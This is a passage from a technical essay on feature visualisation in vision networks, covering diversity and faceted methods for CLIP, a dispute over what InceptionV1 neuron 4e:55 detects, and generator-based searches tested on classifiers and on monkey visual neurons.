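The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. If they choose ten, the method returns ten pictures whether the unit has two facets or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many facets a unit really has. The method has no starting point for a facet that is missing from the photographs.

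### Rewarding pictures for being different

Olah and colleagues, who judged that approach to have had limited success, took a simpler one in *Feature Visualization*. They optimised several pictures together and added a term that rewards them for differing. The comparison uses a layer of the network under study. If h_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, then each picture has a table of numbers, called a Gram matrix:

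M_ij = Σ_p h_i(p) h_j(p)

The table records which channels are active together, but not where. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of pictures a and b:

D = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(M_a, M_b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The search maximises D together with the unit's activation on each picture.

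Suppose a layer has two channels, fur and curves, and two positions. Picture A has fur of strength 2 on the left and a curve of strength 1 on the right, so its table has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Swapping left and right leaves the table unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the search gains nothing by rearranging the picture. A picture with fur of strength 1 and a curve of strength 2 has 1 and 4 on the diagonal. Its similarity to A is (4 + 4)/17 = 0.47, so the search gains by changing what the picture contains.

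For one InceptionV1 unit, an ordinary search produced images of eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The same term produced cats, foxes and cars for neuron 4e:55, the subject of the next section.

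The term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details appear, such as eyes. They also found that the pictures for a unit that responds to balls didn't separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two pictures should be, and by what measure. Nobody has a principled answer, because some facets are missed when the reward for difference is too weak, and false ones appear when it is too strong.

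### Asking for a face or a word

CLIP's neurons made the problem more pressing, because many respond to the same idea in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the costumed hero, drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider". The neuron for Jesus Christ responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name, but its visualisation shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. Goh and colleagues classified 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% to be interpretable. They judged another 18% to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, but with facets that made sense individually.

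Their faceted visualisation lets the researcher choose the kind of picture. Goh developed it from Olah's diversity method. It requires a collection of images on a theme, such as faces, and a simple detector trained to distinguish them from ordinary images. The detector doesn't look at pixels. It takes the activations of one of the network's lower layers, g(x), and gives each a weight, and the list of weights is w. The rest of the network, f, turns those same activations into the unit's activation, so s(x) = f(g(x)). The search maximises

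f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The gradient ∇f measures how much the unit's activation would change if each lower-layer activation increased slightly. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and wᵀ means a sum weighted by w. The product g ⊙ ∇f therefore estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the unit, and the second term is larger when those contributions come through activations typical of the theme.

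A more obvious objective would be f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), which adds the detector's score to the unit's activation, but Goh and colleagues found that it gave much worse pictures. A hypothetical unit that responds to eyes and letters but ignores noses, paired with a face detector, illustrates a likely reason. The last three columns give the increase in the objective when the lower-layer activation increases by one.

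| Lower-layer activation | Unit's gradient | Detector's weight | Unit alone | Detector's score added | Faceted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Letters | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Noses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Maximising the unit's activation alone favours letters. Adding the detector's score favours eyes, but also rewards noses, which don't affect the unit. The faceted objective favours eyes too, but its reward is (1 + w) times the unit's gradient, so anything with a gradient of zero, such as a nose, gets no reward.

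This holds for small changes in any network made of weighted sums and cut-offs at zero, which describes CLIP's convolutional image network up to the layer that Goh and colleagues studied. The safeguard is useful but incomplete. If a detail is very untypical of faces (w = −2) and also inhibits the unit (gradient −1), the reward is +1, and the search will draw the detail even though it lowers the unit's activation. The gradient also changes as the picture changes, so a detail can start to matter partway through a search.

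Goh and colleagues used two collections of portraits for the face detector. They used SUN397, a collection of labelled scenes, for architecture, interiors and nature. OpenAI's summary of the study also shows text and logo facets.

### The surprise neuron

CLIP has dozens of neurons for emotions, including one for surprise. A search guided by the face detector produced an expression of wide-eyed shock for this neuron. The neuron also activates for images in which most of the face is hidden, and for writing, such as the slang "OMG!" and "WTF".

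Goh and colleagues checked the written facet by searching for the captions that CLIP's text network matched most strongly with the neuron. The results were garbled but clear enough, and included "omg!", "shocked", "scare" and "horror theme", although the researchers picked the published captions from a set of 28. This search uses neither a facet detector nor a generated image, so its agreement with the other evidence adds some support for the facet.

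### Did the unit or the detector draw the face?

The facet term pushes the image towards a face, so the presence of a face is weak evidence about the neuron, and the expression is more informative. With the face detector, different emotion neurons produced smiling, crying or shocked faces. Those differences can't come from the detector, which has only learned to tell faces from other images.

Words in the images provide similar evidence. One of the first pictures for a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which Goh and colleagues later learned was the name of a South African television drama. A text detector could have steered the image towards letters, but it could hardly have produced that particular word.

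These cases suggest that the unit influences the details. Whether it responds to faces at all is a separate matter, and two comparisons would help to settle it. The researcher could measure the unit's activation on the finished picture, without the facet term, and compare it with the activation from ordinary photographs of faces. The researcher could also run the face detector with a unit known to ignore faces. If that search produced an equally clear face, the detector would be the likely source. Goh and colleagues published neither comparison. For their overview of the neurons they chose whichever picture, ordinary or faceted, illustrated each neuron best, and they wrote the labels after looking at hundreds of images. The pictures there illustrate conclusions that rest largely on other evidence. (A similar doubt arises when a diffusion search adds a CLIP score to its objective, as a method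 in a later section does.)

Goh and colleagues' other evidence is better. They rendered English words as plain images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most, which tests the text facet without any search. For the Donald Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 images from across the range of activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. This shows that a very strong activation nearly always means Trump, but not that every kind of Trump image produces one. They also warn that such a sample can miss rare categories.

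They also tested whether text written on a photograph changes the model's answers. The finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When they wrote "$$$" over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% of the pixels, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to "piggy bank" for 36.4% of them. Other neurons may have contributed, since the test measured the classifier's answer and not the finance neuron's activation. But the test did not use a facet detector.

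Facets also help explain why some neurons respond to odd mixtures of concepts. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. Goh and colleagues suggest that such concepts overlap in one facet, here the written word, and then spread to other kinds of image. They acknowledge that this could be coincidence, since CLIP has many neurons and each concept has many facets.

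### Larger models and later work

These results date from 2021 and come mainly from RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. Goh and colleagues found neurons of this kind in every CLIP model they examined, but they struggled to make feature visualisation work on the largest ones and didn't know why. Fel and colleagues later found an excess of fine patterns in deeper networks, which is one possible explanation.

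Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, returned to ten neurons of RN50x4 and had to rebuild the original study's online catalogue of visualisations, which was no longer available. Bocini generated new images with a pixel search restrained by little more than small random shifts, and mixed them with real photographs. For each image, 110 participants typed two words for what they saw. The generated images activated the Trump neuron more strongly than any photograph did, yet nobody recognised Trump in them. Participants recognised him 64% to 66% of the time in photographs altered with noise, shuffled pieces or small adversarial changes.

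Bocini didn't test faceted pictures, and a more tightly constrained search might have produced a recognisable image. Still, the result suggests that a readable picture of a facet is probably far from the unit's strongest input. A facet term selects among inputs that people can name, but other inputs activate this neuron most strongly.

Other recent work describes what CLIP's units respond to without generating images. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) follows each neuron's effect through the later layers to the output, finds that the effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images, and describes it with a small set of texts. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extracts features from CLIP and scores whether images or text dominate each one. A set of texts can name several facets without a facet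 detector, but it can't show a facet that is hard to put into words.

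## The cat-and-car neuron: was the mixture in the network or in the method?

InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as the standard example of a polysemantic unit. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, argued that he and his colleagues had misread it, partly because of their visualisation method.

### Why one neuron mattered so much

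The neuron's label gives its layer, 4e, and its number within that layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars excite it. They rejected the idea that it detects something cats and cars have in common. In their view, it responded to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

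The example spread beyond research papers. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, uses it to explain polysemantic neurons and says that this neuron just happened to acquire two unrelated features.

Olah and colleagues cared about neurons like the cat-and-car one because they wanted to explain a network by reading the weights between its neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. They suggested that the mixing comes from superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons spreads a feature over several neurons that already detect other things. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing.

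There was less evidence against a shared feature than the example's fame suggests. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, *Zoom In* offers seven kinds of evidence, including drawn curves, rotated photographs, the weights into and out of the neurons, and a replacement whose weights the researchers set by hand. For 4e:55, it relies on feature visualisation to deny that there is a shared feature, because Olah and colleagues treat feature visualisation as evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. But a picture of a cat's face contains a tapering outline as well as whiskers, and the picture alone can't show how much each contributes to the neuron's response. The dog and the tennis ball raised the same problem in photographs.

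### A V-shaped outline

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis. He claims in it that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, according to the journalist Gao (高, 2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Pointed fox faces, bursts of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

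The fire and the water are the most persuasive items on this list because they have no fur, eyes or shiny metal. If the neuron only combined cats with cars, we wouldn't expect a fireboat to excite it. But V shapes are common, and someone looking for one in a set of photographs will usually find it. The list would be stronger if it included how many of the neuron's most exciting images lack a V and how many images with a clear V fail to excite it.

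Cat legs are also missing from 高's list. Two legs can form a V, but usually an upside-down one. A V detector that ignored orientation would be a different kind of unit from one that responds to a pointed chin.

### How a search could exaggerate fur

According to 高, the essay attributes the mixture to a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way nobody intended. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the network has strong features for them. The search increases the neuron's activation by adding whiskers and fur, and the researcher then interprets the result as an animal.

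But a pixel search uses no ImageNet data except the colour statistics described earlier, so ImageNet's animals can affect the picture only through the weights the network learned from them. If the search adds whiskers because they raise the activation, then the neuron does respond to whiskers, and that response is in the network. The search can still misrepresent how strongly the neuron responds to whiskers relative to other features.

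Suppose a V-shaped outline adds 3 to a unit's activation and each small patch of fur adds 0.2. A photograph of a cat's face has one V and five such patches, so the activation is 4 and fur supplies a quarter of it. A search can produce a picture with one V and twenty patches, which raises the activation to 7 and fur's share to 57%. Anyone who named the unit from the second picture would probably call it a fur detector. Training could plausibly produce such a unit, because many V-shaped things in ImageNet are animals' faces.

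A search can also get stuck on dogs. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds, and 高 describes a basin of dog images that the optimiser can't climb out of. The furry starting image in the two-number example trapped the search in the same way, but here most random starts may do so. If nine in ten do, ten independent searches will all return dogs 35% of the time, even though the unit has a second peak for cars. It would take 44 searches to bring that risk below 1%.

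This bias comes from the method, because the car peak exists and the search misses it. It can't explain the misreading of 4e:55, since searches on that neuron did find cars, but it matters for the dog neurons discussed below.

### Staying near real images, and looking at both ends

According to 高, Cammarata's team changed the procedure in two ways. They tuned the regularisation so that the search follows the activation paths of real images. In the earlier formula, R could grow as the picture's internal activations depart from those that photographs produce. VITAL works on a similar principle. In the invented example, such a penalty would reduce the fur from twenty patches to closer to five.

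A search that stays close to photographs would not remove the fur, or show that the V matters more, because photographs of pointed cat faces have fur in them. Correcting the exaggeration therefore brings back the correlation between the two, a trade-off that Olah and colleagues described in 2017.

Tuning the settings until the pictures make sense can also mislead a researcher, because the pictures may then reflect the tuning rather than what the neuron responds to. Choosing the settings on other neurons and then keeping them fixed for 4e:55 would reduce this risk.

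The team also looked for whatever suppresses the neuron most. Negative examples go back at least to *Feature Visualization*, but here they help decide between two explanations of the neuron. Wheels suppress 4e:55, which is odd if it detects cats and cars, since wheels are part of cars. It makes more sense if the neuron detects pointed outlines, because round ones are a natural opposite.

The older interpretation can also explain the wheels. Wheels are most visible when a car is seen from the side, so a neuron for car fronts might well have negative weights from wheel detectors. Similarly, a neuron for cat faces might have negative weights from detectors for rounder faces.

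*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that in late layers, such as the one directly after 4e, the relationship between a unit's most exciting and most inhibiting images seems arbitrary. People could learn to predict one from the other in the first layer but not in later ones. Round shapes in the most inhibiting images of 4e:55 are therefore weak evidence that pointed shapes excite it, unless this neuron is an exception.

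InceptionV1 also replaces negative totals with zero, so suppression is visible only in the value before that cut-off. *Curve Detectors*, which examines neurons in an earlier layer, reports that one neuron averages about −200 before the cut-off and fires in just 11% of cases. If 4e:55 is similar, it will usually send zero to the next layer for both a photograph of a wheel and a photograph of a blank wall. Roundness would then change the neuron's output only when something else in the image excites it, such as a fox's face beside a ball. The study of inhibition generates images that excite and inhibit a unit at once, and these would show what roundness does in 4e:55 better than the most suppressing image alone.

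### The dog neurons that carried a car

In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a circuit (a group of neurons and the weights between them) in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition.

A small example shows how a network could use such an arrangement. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different kind of dog. A dog makes one of them output 1, and a car makes all three output 1. A later neuron adds the three values, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative total with zero, so it outputs 1 for a car and 0 for any of the dogs. The network can recover the car only if some later neuron has weights of this sort.

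Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. His team reportedly used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera with its two sides symmetrical, as with a car seen from the front or a dog looking into the lens. The car signal combines with this "facing forwards" information and continues to deeper layers, where separate circuits process cars and dogs. Earlier visualisations had shown only dogs because the search had fallen into the dog basin.

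The stronger half of this argument is that no later part of the network recovers a car signal from these neurons. Superposition predicts weights that do so, and other researchers can check for them without interpreting a picture. But their absence shows only that the network doesn't use the neurons to store a car. It doesn't establish that the neurons detect objects facing the viewer. Photographs of dogs in profile would help test that, since a dog neuron should respond to them and a facing neuron should not. An owl or a wardrobe seen from the front should activate a facing neuron but not a dog neuron.

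Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no second published example. Losing its first example weakens the superposition hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a network could also mix features without forming this kind of circuit.

### From almost none to 99%

Early researchers could interpret almost nothing in InceptionV1's last layer. 高 puts the old estimate at 5% of neurons. Cammarata reports that 99–100% are easily interpretable in a version of the network with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements. 高 gives a figure of over 99% for the last layer of modern architectures such as ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from vision transformers.

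Both the network and the method changed between the two figures, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. That would take four measurements, with the old and new methods each applied to the old and new networks. 高 reports that the new tools raise the share a good deal on the original InceptionV1, but gives no number.

Cammarata attributes much of the mixture to the network. He says that architectural problems made its later layers overflow and that weak tools then made the problem worse. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. The improved version learned from the same photographs, so ImageNet's many animals can't be the whole explanation.

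Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in a small network will each respond to unrelated things, because there are too few neurons to represent them separately. He found instead that the small networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is more direct evidence than reinterpreting any one neuron, though it still depends on someone's judgement of what counts as unrelated.

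For neurons that remain odd, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's responses grow outwards like the branches of a tree. His example is a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to green broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed flowers and the broccoli would think the mixture arbitrary.

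The difficulty with this idea is that a patient researcher can connect almost any two things, including a cat and a car, by a few sensible steps. But the idea is testable, because it predicts that the intermediate responses should appear during training before the distant ones. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow over training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. If the car response in 4e:55 grew out of the cat response through pointed shapes, saved copies of the network from different stages of training should show it.

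"Easily interpretable" also needs a baseline, because people who can choose any description after seeing the images will often find one that fits. Judges could rate random mixtures of neurons in the same way. If they found most of these mixtures interpretable too, the 99% figure would mean much less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study of language models, includes a baseline of random directions.

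### What the critics dispute

The essay attracted attention outside the field. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had praised it. Altman was not a disinterested reader, since OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

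*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University sees little more than a hunch in the essay, and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

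Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 99% can both be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons in one layer of an image network for which people can find a clear description. Hilton's is the share of a far larger model's workings that anyone can explain. Even with a label for every neuron, we still wouldn't know how thousands of them together produce an answer, which may be part of what Potts means by the underlying problems.

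Nanda also objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) explains that his team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering before the essay appeared, and was instead trying to solve problems that bear directly on AI safety. By that standard, a better account of 4e:55 would matter little even if it were correct.

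Cammarata replied that some people have taken his claims too far. He said that the news is limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He thereby concedes much of Potts's and Hilton's case. But none of these objections addresses the V shape, and the follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns only language models.

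### Tests that would separate the readings

The disagreement about 4e:55 is narrow enough to settle by experiment. The table gives the activation expected under each reading. The last column is for the compromise from the invented example, a V detector whose activation also rises slightly when fur is present.

| Image | Cats and cars, nothing shared | V-shaped outline | V with some help from fur |
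|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped flames or jets of water | low | high | fairly high |
| Round-faced cat | high | low | low to middling |
| The same cat with a pointed face | high | high | highest |
| Car with a blunt, rounded front | high | low | low |
| Fur with no outline | low to middling | low | low to middling |

The V with no cat or car and the round-faced cat are the most useful images, because the readings differ most in what they predict for them. The simplest version would warp the face in one photograph of a cat in small steps from round to pointed, keeping the fur, colours and background the same. If the neuron detects a V, its activation should rise steadily as the face narrows, whereas if it detects cats, its activation should stay roughly level as long as the face still looks like a cat's. The researcher should record the value before the cut-off, since otherwise every suppressed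 image would score zero.

A plain black V on a white page would be a poorer test, because it looks so unlike an ordinary photograph that a weak response would prove little. Defenders of the V hypothesis also have to state in advance which angles and orientations count. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by saying that the V was too wide or the wrong way up.

Researchers can also test a neuron by swapping parts of photographs. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), which uses cat faces and car fronts as an example of polysemanticity, replaced patches of images and measured the effect on a neuron. Aligned replacements raised the activation significantly more than random, misaligned or shuffled ones. For 4e:55, a researcher could paste a fox's pointed muzzle into a photograph, then paste in the same muzzle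 cut into small pieces and rearranged. The rearranged muzzle keeps the fur but loses the outline, so the difference in activation would measure how much the outline matters.

A test based on the network's weights needs no altered images. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits polysemantic neurons into purer features by identifying the circuit behind each response. On 4e:55, the same approach could show whether cat and car photographs excite the neuron through the same lower-layer neurons. If both act mainly through detectors for slanted edges that meet at a point, Cammarata is right about the V. If cats act through whisker and fur detectors and cars through detectors for metal and headlights, the original reading in *Zoom In* is right. A mixed result is also possible, with shared edge detectors contributing most of the activation and fur detectors adding some for cats. In that case, the neuron always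 responded to both the V and the fur, and the search misrepresented how much each mattered.

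## Searching inside an image generator: classifier units and monkey neurons

Penalties can keep a search close to natural images, but someone has to write them and choose their weights. In 2016, researchers began to use a trained image generator instead. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched over a generator's input, so they tried only images that the generator could produce. Their pictures looked much more realistic than earlier ones, but it was harder to tell how much of each picture came from the unit rather than the generator. Neuroscientists ran a better test of this ten years later, when they used two different generators to search for images that excited each monkey neuron they studied.

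### From pixels to a latent code

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator to rebuild photographs from their activations in CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. It used the 4,096 activations from a late layer called fc6. The generator's training penalised differences between the rebuilt image and the original, both in the pixels and in CaffeNet's activations. It also penalised images that a further network could tell apart from real photographs.

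These 4,096 numbers are the latent code z in the earlier formula, and the generator is G. The computer first works out how each pixel affects the unit's activation, as in pixel search. It then works out how each number in the code affects the pixels, and combines the two by the chain rule. Each step changes the code as follows:

z ← (1 − λ)z + η ∂s(G(z))/∂z

Here η is the step size. The factor (1 − λ) comes from a mild penalty on large codes and shrinks the code slightly towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.005. This calculation mostly removes fine speckle in the pixel gradient, because hardly any change to the code would make the generator produce it.

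They also kept every number in the code between 0 and 3σ, where σ is that number's standard deviation over a set of ordinary photographs. The lower limit is zero because fc6 never outputs negative values. These limits improved the pictures substantially, but they apply to each number separately, so a code can still combine 4,096 ordinary values in a way that no photograph would produce.

The choice of code also affects the picture. When the researchers used generators that reverse CaffeNet's earlier, convolutional layers, the search returned the same fragments repeated across the image. With fc6 it returned whole objects. They suggest that each number in an early layer controls only a small patch, so nothing in the search coordinates the patches to produce one robin rather than four. The unit was the same in both cases, so a whole object in the picture is weak evidence that the unit requires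 one.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron. The published images are therefore good examples of what a unit responds to, but probably not the inputs with the strongest activation the method could find.

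### Does the content come from the unit or the generator?

To find out, they trained three new networks, each with 2,000 classes. Half were the usual ImageNet classes and the other half were altered copies of those classes. For the first network, they cut the images in the altered classes into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred them. They then visualised the class outputs with the original generator, which had learned only from normal photographs.

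The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail respectively, while the pictures for normal classes mostly looked normal. A generator that imposed its own layout, colours and sharpness would have made the two sets look alike. The test works well for these broad properties, but it can't show whether a twig beside a bird comes from the unit or from the generator's tendency to draw birds on twigs. It also can't reveal a feature that the generator is unable to draw.

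Some pictures showed patches of dog fur instead of a whole dog. The researchers tested whether the generator caused this, using five classes with the same problem. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs, for instance, showed a bus in a standard view. They moved such photographs into a separate class and trained a new network. Images generated for the new class showed whole buses with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore produce whole buses, and they had been missing earlier because of what the unit had learned.

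They also visualised one classifier at many stages of its training. Early on, the output for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and much later it showed the trunks themselves. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier.

Another search generated videos for a network that classifies human activities. The frames of these videos didn't follow smoothly from one another. The researchers then ran a test that needed no generator, shuffling the frames of a real video. The network's classification hardly changed, which showed that it was ignoring the order of the frames.

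The method also worked on a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes in 205 categories, even though the generator had been trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects. People had labelled one unit in this network a detector of television screens after looking at real photographs. The generated pictures suggested that it also responds to people on television.

The generator produced worse pictures for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and still worse ones for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator works better for networks like the one it was trained to invert, or that depth weakens the gradient. If either is right, a poor picture of a ResNet unit is weak evidence about the unit. The generator also produced poor faces of people and animals, even for units that respond to faces.

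### Plug and Play: separate terms for realism, the unit and noise

Searches in the latent code kept returning the same composition. For the class "cardoon", a plant like a thistle, nearly every picture was a close-up of one plant on a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues noticed in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) that these pictures resembled the nine photographs that activate the unit most, rather than the class as a whole. The searches therefore shared a known weakness of top dataset examples, even though the generator produced realistic images.

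Their remedy was to treat the search as sampling. A maximising search looks for the single best image, whereas a sampler should return each image as often as its probability warrants. They defined that probability as p(z)p(y|z), where p(z) is how likely the code is to come from a real photograph and p(y|z) is the classifier's probability for class y. Each step has three parts:

z ← z + ε₁ ∂log p(z)/∂z + ε₂ ∂log p(y|z)/∂z + noise of size ε₃

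The ε₁ term makes the image more like a generic photograph, the ε₂ term makes the classifier more confident in the chosen class, and the noise moves the search to new places. For a unit inside the network, the ε₂ term increases that unit's activation instead. Earlier methods are special cases of this search. Unrestricted pixel search has only the ε₂ term, and the 2016 code search adds an ε₁ term that only shrinks the code.

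There is no known formula for p(z), but a network trained to remove noise can estimate the slope of log p(z). Suppose one number in the code has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its current value is 3. A network trained to remove noise with a variance of 0.1 would estimate the clean value as 2.91. Dividing the correction by the noise variance gives (2.91 − 3)/0.1 = −0.9, close to the true slope of −1.

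The first noise-removing network modelled the codes poorly. The researchers built a better one from parts they already had, using the generator to turn a code into an image and AlexNet to turn that image into a new code. The ε₁ term pulls the search towards codes that come back nearly unchanged. This checks the combination of numbers in a code, which separate limits on each number could not do.

Sampling also changes what we can conclude from a picture. Suppose nine in ten of the plausible images are close-ups of a plant and one in ten show a field of them, and the classifier gives close-ups a probability of 0.90 and fields 0.99. A search that maximises the classifier's probability returns a picture of a field. A sampler weights each kind of image by how common it is as well as by the classifier's probability, so it returns close-ups 89% of the time (0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, against 0.1 × 0.99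 = 0.099 for fields). The samples are a better guide to the ordinary images that excite the unit, but the proportion of each kind depends largely on the photographs used to train the realism term.

In practice the method was barely a sampler. The best pictures came from ε₁ = 0.00001, ε₂ = 1 and a noise level of ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, whereas under the formula behind the method, a step of 1 requires noise of about 1.4. Nguyen and colleagues found that more noise often made the pictures worse. The method was closer to ordinary gradient ascent with a slight pull towards realism, so the frequency of each kind of picture is not a reliable estimate of anything.

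The pictures were still more varied. For an AlexNet neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector, the method produced several kinds of human face, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. Unlike *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, it did not require the researcher to choose a number of groups in advance. The human faces also show that a generator of this kind can produce them, so the poor faces in the earlier pictures are weak evidence about the units.

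When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, the method failed on "people" and "giraffe", neither of which was a category in the generator's training set. Some unrecognisable images also scored highly for the intended caption. Restricting the search to a generator's images evidently makes such results less common but doesn't eliminate them.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest because diffusion models have replaced these generators in most work. Later searches vary a text prompt or guide the diffusion model directly, but they still combine an objective for the unit with something that keeps the images realistic.

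### Two generators for the same neuron

The tests so far changed the network under study and kept the generator fixed. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026), Wang and Ponce instead changed the generator while studying the same neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

Their first generator, DeePSim, reverses fc6. Most of its pictures look like textures with no complete object. The second, BigGAN, learned to draw a chosen ImageNet category, and its pictures nearly always contain an object. Its code has 256 numbers, half for the category and half for things like pose and size.

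As a set, BigGAN's pictures are much closer to photographs than DeePSim's, with an FID of 10 against 197. But BigGAN could closely match fewer real images. When Wang and Ponce tried to reproduce 101 particular photographs, DeePSim's versions had a median correlation of 0.89 with the originals, and BigGAN's only 0.60. BigGAN often put a human-like figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed.

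They implanted electrodes in three areas of the cortex in two male macaques. V1 is the first to receive visual signals and is known for its response to edges, V4 comes later, and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) later still. In each session they chose one electrode site and ran a search with each generator. Most sites picked up several neighbouring cells rather than a single neuron. They kept 154 of the 170 sessions and discarded the rest because they were short or unstable.

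The monkey experiments used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES because nobody can calculate a gradient for a neuron in a living brain. The algorithm proposed a batch of codes scattered around a central one, and the monkey saw the image generated from each code for a tenth of a second. Each image's score was the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The algorithm then moved the centre towards the highest-scoring codes, reshaped the scatter accordingly, and proposed another batch.

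Wang and Ponce mixed the images from the two searches, so a tired monkey or a drifting electrode would affect both. They used the same algorithm for both generators but different step sizes, which they had tuned on artificial networks. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two batches.

| Area | DeePSim (textures) succeeded | BigGAN (objects) succeeded | Final response, textures against objects |
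|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | significantly higher for textures |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 0.90 against 0.78 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 0.82 against 0.82 |

The numbers in the last column are fractions of the highest average the site reached in either search. They cover only the sessions where both searches succeeded by a slightly looser test (24 in V4 and 61 in PIT), so they probably understate the advantage of textures in V4.

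The V1 result shows that relying on a single generator can be badly misleading. Someone who had only BigGAN would have concluded that the search couldn't raise the firing of any of these ten sites, but DeePSim raised it in all of them. BigGAN's first images excited the V1 sites more than DeePSim's did, so the starting score didn't predict which search would end higher.

BigGAN is also the more complicated generator, so it may be harder to search. Wang and Ponce reply that textures would then have done better in every area, but the advantage of textures disappeared in PIT. This reply is fair because the generators and search settings were the same in all three areas. The study doesn't show which property of the generators matters, though, because they differ in design, training and the images they produce, and it didn't vary these one at a time.

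Artificial networks gave a different result. Wang and Ponce ran 97,730 gradient-based searches on units in two versions of ResNet-50. The median activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.12 with BigGAN, and DeePSim produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the class outputs. They conclude that current networks don't respond equally well to both kinds of image, as PIT does.

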